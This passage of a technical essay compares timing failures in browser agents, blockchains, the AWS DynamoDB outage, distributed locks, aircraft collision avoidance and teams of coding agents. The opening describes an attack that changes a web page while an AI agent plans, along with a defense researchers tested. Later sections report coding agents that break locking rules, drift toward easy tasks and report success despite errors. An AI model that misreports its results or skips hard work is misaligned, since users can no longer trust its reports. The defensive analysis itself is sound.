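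As a defense, Jiang and colleagues record changes to the page while the agent plans. Just before the agent acts, a program checks the record and, if it finds a relevant change, cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this defense to one of the agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in every case without the defense and never failed with it. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference.

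The browser cannot inspect a page and click on it in one atomic step, so a gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the two. The agent's planning took between 10 and 15 seconds, so under the model, an attacker has at most a 2.6 percent chance per attempt. In 1,000 attempts each, one attack strategy succeeded twice and the other three times.

Jiang and colleagues consider the remaining gap impractical to exploit because an attacker cannot observe when planning ends. However, the file-system defenses also depended on attackers being unable to time their moves. Even if the assumption holds, an attacker with a 0.3 percent chance of success per attempt would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

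The defense can also cancel actions after harmless changes, as same-version guards do, so a page with rotating advertisements may interrupt the agent repeatedly. A hostile page could change constantly and stop the agent from ever acting. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action with a condition, and the browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held. This would close the gap, but a page that kept changing the relevant element could still block the agent.

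### Atomic transactions in a chosen order

On a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, there may be no gap to exploit, because the network executes transactions one at a time and each either completes or has no effect. But whoever assembles the next block chooses the order of its transactions, and on many networks anyone can see the transactions that are waiting.

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder et al., 2019) documented how bots on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, watched for profitable opportunities and outbid each other on fees to have their transactions executed first. Daian and colleagues estimated that bots had earned at least $6 million from one simple type of trade. They introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit available to miners, who controlled the order of transactions at the time.

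Atomic steps do not prevent this, as a small trade shows. Some exchanges are programs that hold a pool of two currencies and raise the price of one when somebody buys it. In a common design, the product of the two amounts stays constant, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds $1,000 and 600 tokens, so the product is 600,000. A user who spends $300 would normally receive 138 tokens. An attacker who sees the order can trade just before and just after it.

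| Transaction | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 600 |
| The attacker buys 100 tokens for $200 | 1,200 | 500 |
| The user buys 100 tokens for $300 | 1,500 | 400 |
| The attacker sells 100 tokens for $300 | 1,200 | 500 |

The attacker gains $100, and the user receives 38 fewer tokens. This is called a sandwich attack. The pool's invariant holds after every step, and the outcome is serializable because the transactions ran one at a time, but the user's price still depends on the order the network used. By contrast, when a budget is checked and paid from in one atomic step, an attacker who controls the order can decide which bill gets paid but cannot cause an overdraft.

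The user can make the price part of the atomic step by setting a minimum number of tokens to receive. If the minimum is 130, the transaction fails whenever the price has risen too far to deliver that many. The attacker can then buy only about $36 worth of tokens beforehand, which limits the profit to about $23. A low minimum gives little protection. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade from March 2025 in which someone exchanged 220,000 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar per unit, and received only about 5,000 units of a similar currency after a sandwich attack.

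### Hiding transactions and ordering them by arrival

Many blockchains now hide waiting transactions or restrict who can influence their order. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched for sandwich attacks on transactions protected in these ways between July 2023 and June 2026.

| Blockchain | Protection | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Solana | Senders forward transactions only to upcoming block producers | 28.0 million |
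| Tron | Block producers process transactions in order of arrival | 38,567 |
| Ethereum | Users send transactions through private channels | 30,607 |
| Base | One operator keeps the queue hidden | 1,889 |
| Arbitrum | One operator keeps the queue hidden | 0 |
| Monad | Senders forward transactions only to upcoming block producers | 0 |

For comparison, Heimbach and colleagues found 1.79 million attacks on Ethereum's public transactions, so private channels may well help there. But a count of zero does not show that a design is secure. Arbitrum's protection resembles Base's, while Monad's resembles Solana's. Monad had also operated for less than a year, and the count includes only bots that made at least 100 attacks, most of them profitable.

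Hidden transactions leaked in several ways. On Ethereum, 63 percent of the victims' transactions appeared in the records of auction services, which reveal pending trades to other traders and return part of the resulting profit to the user. Another 2,875 transactions became visible when the network published a block and then discarded it.

Initially, half of the attacks on Solana took place in blocks from producers with an unusually high share of attacks. After large investors withdrew their support from suspected producers, the proportion of attacks in such producers' blocks fell to 2 percent, but there were still about 20,000 attacks a day. Users of certain trading applications then made up a disproportionate share of the victims.

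Attackers did not always need to see a transaction before attacking it. On Base, three accounts made similar purchases about every two minutes, and a bot apparently predicted them. Gogol and colleagues found no sustained attacks on Base or four similar networks between January and September 2025, but they searched only within single blocks, while this bot placed its trades in neighboring blocks. Its 239 attacks earned $206 before fees, which fits the study's conclusion that such attacks were not economically significant.

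Processing transactions in order of arrival stops attackers from buying an earlier place, but it rewards speed. Tron's operators say their system blocks about 98 percent of attempts to jump ahead. Heimbach and colleagues dispute this because 74 to 96 percent of each bot's attacks succeeded. However, they counted only attacks in which the bot had got ahead of the victim, so these rates do not measure how often bots failed to get ahead.

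### What each defense removes

The defenses for agents and blockchains take away different things that an attacker needs.

| Defense | What it removes | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing tools, or checking just before acting | Most of the gap | Hit the short gap that remains |
| Testing a condition as part of the write | The whole gap | Push the result to the limit, or make the action fail |
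| Private channels | Most of the view of pending actions | Use leaks or predict the action |
| Encryption until the order is final | The view from inside the network | Learn of the action before encryption or predict it |
| Order of arrival | The ability to buy an earlier place | Win by being faster |

Encryption would prevent many of the leaks that Heimbach and colleagues found, but it would also hide transactions from traders who keep prices consistent between exchanges. Only a condition inside the atomic write gives a guarantee that holds whatever order the transactions run in, and that guarantee covers only safety. The user in the example receives at least 130 tokens or keeps the $300, but an attacker who always buys first can stop the trade from ever going through.

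## What deployed systems show

Bad timing can also bring down a deployed system without an attack. On October 19, 2025, an automated process at Amazon Web Services (AWS) acted on a check that had gone stale. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events.

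### An old plan that replaced a new one

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines behind each of DynamoDB's names, or endpoints. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in different locations so that updates continue if one fails.

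Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the endpoints one after another. Each update is an atomic transaction, so an endpoint never mixes two plans. An Enactor has to retry if another is updating the same endpoint. After an Enactor finishes, it deletes all plans that are much older than the one it applied.

In the following reconstruction, the plan numbers are invented.

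| Enactor A | Enactor B | Plan at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | | 99 |
| Falls behind because it has to retry several updates | Applies plan 120 to every endpoint | 120 |
| Applies plan 100 to the main endpoint | Starts its clean-up | 100 |
| | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

The deletion removed every address for the main endpoint at 11:48 PM Pacific time. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 AM.

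Each update was atomic, but the check and the updates together were not. The design was safe only if an Enactor finished before its plan became old enough to delete, and nothing enforced this assumption of bounded delay. The clean-up relied on the same assumption, because it deleted plans based on age, without checking whether an endpoint was using them. If each transaction had compared the new plan with the one in place, it would have rejected plan 100. A single Enactor would also have avoided the conflict, but then one failure could have stopped all updates.

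AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

Other services took much longer to recover than DynamoDB.

| Service | Period of disruption | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM | 2 h 52 min |
| EC2, which rents out virtual computers | 11:48 PM to 1:50 PM | 14 h 2 min |
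| Network Load Balancer, which spreads requests across machines | 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM | 8 h 39 min |

Two of these delays were themselves timing failures. In EC2, a management program holds a lease on each physical server, which lapses unless the program keeps checking in. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases lapsed during the outage, and EC2 does not start new virtual computers on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to renew that the renewals timed out before it could finish. Its retries lengthened the queue until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

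The load balancers, meanwhile, began checking new machines before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines failed the check, so the system repeatedly removed them from service and restored them when they passed. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed checks.

AWS had its own records and a strong interest in finding the right cause, so its account is good evidence of how the outage happened. AWS calls the collision between the two Enactors unlikely but does not estimate how unlikely, and it does not explain why Enactor A was so slow.

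### Locks that expire

A lease is a lock that expires. If the holder of an ordinary lock crashes, other clients may wait forever, so distributed systems usually set a time limit. But a holder that is merely slow may keep working after its lease expires. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, explained how this can corrupt data and proposed fencing tokens as a remedy. Each time the lock service grants the lock, it also issues a token, which is a number higher than the last. The storage service records the highest token it has received and rejects requests with a lower one.

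Suppose a lock lasts 30 seconds and two programs each want to add a line to the same file.

| Time | Event | Highest token seen by storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Program 1 acquires the lock and token 33 | 32 |
| 1 s | Program 1 reads the file | 33 |
| 2 s | Program 1 pauses | 33 |
| 30 s | The lock expires | 33 |
| 35 s | Program 2 acquires the lock and token 34 | 33 |
| 36 s | Program 2 reads the file | 34 |
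| 37 s | Program 2 writes the file with its new line | 34 |
| 45 s | Program 1 resumes and tries to write its own version | 34 |

Program 1 read the file before program 2 added its line, so program 1's write erases that line unless storage checks tokens. Storage that checks tokens rejects the write because program 1's token (33) is lower than program 2's (34).

Reads need tokens as well. Suppose program 1 resumed at 36.5 seconds, between program 2's read and its write. If storage checked tokens only on writes, it would not yet have recorded token 34, so it would accept program 1's version, and program 2 would then overwrite it. Kleppmann therefore recommends tokens for every access under the lock.

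Checking the time before writing does not solve the problem for Program 1, since the pause may come between the check and the write. Some programs stop while they reclaim unused memory, occasionally for minutes. A network can also delay the write after the program sends it. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages took about 90 seconds to arrive, and notes that HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

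Kleppmann's main target was Redlock, an algorithm that spreads an expiring lock over several servers (typically five) running the data store Redis. A program holds the lock if a majority of the servers grant it. Redlock issues no increasing numbers, and Kleppmann argued that it is safe only if message delays, pauses and clock errors stay within limits. For example, program 1 obtains the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so C releases the lock early, and program 2 obtains it from C, D and E while program 1 still counts A, B and C as its majority.

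In another of Kleppmann's examples, program 1 pauses while the servers' replies are on their way. The lock expires and program 2 acquires it. Program 1 then resumes, reads the old replies and acts as if it holds the lock.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and blogs as antirez (2016), replied the next day that the algorithm already prevents this. A program reads its clock before it requests the lock and again after it receives the replies. If program 1 started at 0 seconds and wakes at 40, it finds that a 30-second lock has expired and does not use it. The same check catches messages delayed by any length of time.

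Redlock needs clocks that measure elapsed time with limited error, but they don't have to agree on the time of day. With an error of up to 10 percent, a server might release a 30-second lock after 27 seconds. A program that stops when its own clock has counted 24 seconds is still safe, because it stops after at most 26.4 seconds. Sanfilippo considered it realistic to assume limited error, provided that administrators do not reset the clocks. He agreed that Redis should switch to a type of clock that cannot jump when someone changes the system time.

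Sanfilippo was right about the pause during acquisition, but the second clock reading cannot detect a pause that comes after it, like the one in the table above. He accepted that Redlock has this problem and pointed out that every expiring lock shares it. He objected to the remedy, arguing that if storage can reject outdated writes by itself, there is little need for a strict lock. People often use locks because the resource cannot check anything, for instance when they control the movement of physical objects or call another company's service.

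For resources that can check, Sanfilippo suggested using the random identifier that Redlock already attaches to each lock. A program first stamps the file with its identifier and later writes only if the stamp is unchanged. This prevents the lost line, as long as storage compares the stamp and writes in one atomic step. But random identifiers have no order. If program 1 pauses before stamping the file, it can resume later and replace program 2's stamp, and storage will then reject program 2's write even though program 2 holds the lock. If the identifiers were increasing numbers instead, storage would reject program 1.

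Both remedies therefore move the decisive check from the program to the resource, and neither needs a limit on pauses. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later guide on Sanfilippo's website, also recommends fencing tokens or a consensus-based system if a failed lock would be catastrophic. The Enactors at AWS had a similar weakness nine years after this exchange, because they compared the ages of plans before the updates rather than inside them.

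Kleppmann also distinguished between locks for efficiency and locks for correctness. If two programs sometimes do the same calculation, they waste only a little computing time, so a simple lock on one server is enough.

### Two aircraft that choose the same direction

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Aircraft on a collision course cannot wait for a lock. In an introductory booklet, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes how the TCAS II units on the two aircraft coordinate.

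Each TCAS unit sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left before closest approach. Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots, for example, have 30 seconds. If the danger is serious, TCAS issues an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

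The two aircraft must not both climb or both descend. A unit that chooses to climb therefore sends the other a message that restricts it to descending. Before choosing, each unit checks for such a message. If it has received one, it normally takes the opposite direction. Otherwise, it chooses based on the positions and movements of the aircraft. In most encounters, one unit detects the danger slightly before the other, so they effectively act one at a time.

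Occasionally both units detect the conflict at the same time and choose the same direction. If each reversed its choice on discovering the clash, they would clash again, like the two robots that keep swapping places. TCAS avoids this by using the aircraft's unique transponder addresses. If both units choose to climb, the aircraft with the higher address changes to a descent and the other continues to climb.

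A similar rule applies if the situation changes later. The aircraft with the lower address may reverse its instruction and inform the other aircraft, which then reverses its own. This can happen only once per encounter.

The tie-break removes the need for turns, but it still assumes bounded delay, because the message must arrive early enough for the aircraft to move apart. Units repeat their messages every second while the instruction lasts, so losing a single message adds a delay of about a second. Slides that the FAA presented at a 2024 international aviation meeting also list a processing cycle of one second.

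TCAS is designed for pilots to begin a climb or descent within 5 seconds of an advisory, and to respond to a reversal within 2.5 seconds. At the usual rate of 1,500 feet per minute, each further second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet per aircraft.

Pilots may also do the opposite of what TCAS instructs, as happened in a near collision over Japan in 2001 and in the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Even when the two units coordinate opposite directions, the aircraft can still converge because the units do not control them. Engineers later improved the logic for cases in which one pilot follows the instruction, the other does not, and both aircraft move the same way, according to the FAA booklet.

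The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would cause some critical near collisions, but that the total would be less than a tenth of the number without it. This estimate accounts for pilot behavior and errors in reported altitude, which a proof of the tie-break would leave out. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* explains that regulators assessed a newer system, ACAS X, with the same safety simulation. The amendment's provisions became applicable in November 2022.

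### Locks in teams of coding agents

Developers of coding agents also started with locks and often abandoned them. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, early 2026) describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. The agents initially had equal roles and used a shared file, protected by a lock, to see what others were doing and claim a task.

Cursor's agents kept the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, tried to acquire it twice, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, since they spent most of their time waiting. Lyu and colleagues found a similar slowdown in their controlled comparison. But the Cursor agents also broke the locking rules, and proofs that assume correct locking don't cover that.

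Lin then tried optimistic concurrency control, which needs no locks. This was more robust, but agents began to avoid difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes. This problem was no longer about timing, and Lin dealt with it by separating roles. Planners divide up the project, and workers each complete one task without talking to one another. Hundreds of workers built a web browser this way in about a week.

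*Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer account, explains that the team also tried an integrator, an agent that all changes had to pass through. It became a bottleneck, so the team removed it. Requiring every change to be free of errors was just as harmful, because a single mistake could stop everyone while many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs.

The final design allows a small, steady number of errors and leaves them for later agents to fix. Lin suggests a final round of repairs before release. Like CoAgent, this approach allows temporary violations, which are acceptable in unfinished software but not in payments.

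*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes Anthropic's first experiment, in which Carlini assigned 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by creating a lock, a text file with the task's name, and sending it to a shared repository managed by Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code.

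Course slides from UT Austin give a simplified version of the commands. An agent writes the file, records it in its own copy, fetches the latest changes and then pushes its claim to the shared repository. Two agents can write the same claim in their own copies, but Git rejects the second push until that agent has taken in the first agent's changes, which show that the task is already claimed. Because the push is atomic, it doesn't matter that the agents' earlier view of the task list was out of date.

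The agents' changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts. The method worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. It failed when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because this was effectively one large task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for a random selection. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files the agents' compiler had handled. Different agents therefore found different bugs and could work in parallel again. The team finished a 100,000-line compiler after nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

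Later teams were much larger. In July 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reported that Cursor had replaced Git with its own version control system because Git's locks could not handle so many agents. The peak rate rose from about 1,000 changes an hour to about 1,000 a second. An agent that thinks for one minute between reading and committing would miss about 17 changes at the old peak rate and 60,000 at the new one. Most would not affect its work, but the agent would not have time to check them all.

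Cursor had its old and new systems rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its documentation, using the same models and time limit. With one model, the new system passed 80 percent of a hidden set of tests in four hours, while the old one went so badly off course that the team paused it before the second hour. This comparison is stronger evidence than an account of a single project, but the systems differed in many ways, so it does not isolate the effect of better concurrency control. One problem the new system had to address was two planners unknowingly designing the same thing in different ways, which locking individual files would not prevent.

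*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own machine and its own branch of the code. One lead agent divided up the work, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, whose transactions handled simultaneous writes.

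Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. Once an agent has proved a statement, no later proof can make it wrong as long as the definitions stay the same, and the researchers had supplied those in advance. In CALM theorem terms, the set of proved statements is monotonic. An agent with an outdated view may repeat another agent's work, but it won't invalidate anything. A program also checks every proof and catches faulty ones.

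Ordinary software lacks these advantages. *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026) gives an example of a problem human developers have always had, in which one developer changes an interface while another writes code for the old version. Giving each developer a separate copy of the files does not prevent this, and the error may not appear until someone combines the work.

Some systems still use locks. *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes an experimental feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that combines file locks with a shared list of tasks and their dependencies. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (rulestack, 2026) reports a session of about two hours in which all the agents used the same copy of the code, and two locks made them queue for the writes that could collide. Another approach is to record possible conflicts before work begins. *Crazy Agent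 Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes Intent, a system whose task graph marks which tasks block each other and which conflict.

These accounts are useful because the developers saw the failures and can explain what they changed. But most of the authors work for companies that sell the tools, and developers have less reason to write about projects that failed. Models also improved between the experiments, so better coordination alone does not explain the success of later teams.

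### Failures that nobody reports

We can't tell from these cases how often agents act on outdated information. AWS promises a public summary only when a problem has "broad and significant customer impact", which excludes most small errors. Even the DynamoDB failure could easily have gone unnoticed. If plan 100 had been slightly too recent for the clean-up to delete, the main endpoint would have used an outdated list of machines until the next update. That may have happened many times before October 2025 without anyone noticing.

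Silent errors are also likely among language-model agents. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, two agents both reported success despite an error. Users noticed the lost update in deer-flow only because their to-do lists vanished.

Counts of visible conflicts can miss incompatible changes. *The Multi-Agent Coordination Problem* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 142,000 code changes proposed by AI agents, with a conflict rate of 27.67 percent. Only about 29,000 of those changes, a fifth of the total, are conflicting, so the percentage presumably refers to a subset. More importantly, the dataset counts conflicts that Git detected because it could not combine two changes. Git may combine code written for an outdated interface without any warning.

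Aviation authorities have better data because TCAS also leaves a record of encounters that end safely. Newer versions automatically broadcast each instruction to ground receivers and repeat it every eight seconds. A review of operational experience found that pilots told to "adjust vertical speed" sometimes increased it when they should have reduced it. The FAA says the next version changed the instruction to "level off", although such mistakes had not caused the accidents in Japan and Germany.

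Agent systems could keep similar records by logging which version of the data each agent had read when it committed a change, as S-Bus does. Without such records, we can't tell whether ten reported outages came from a hundred stale reads or a million.
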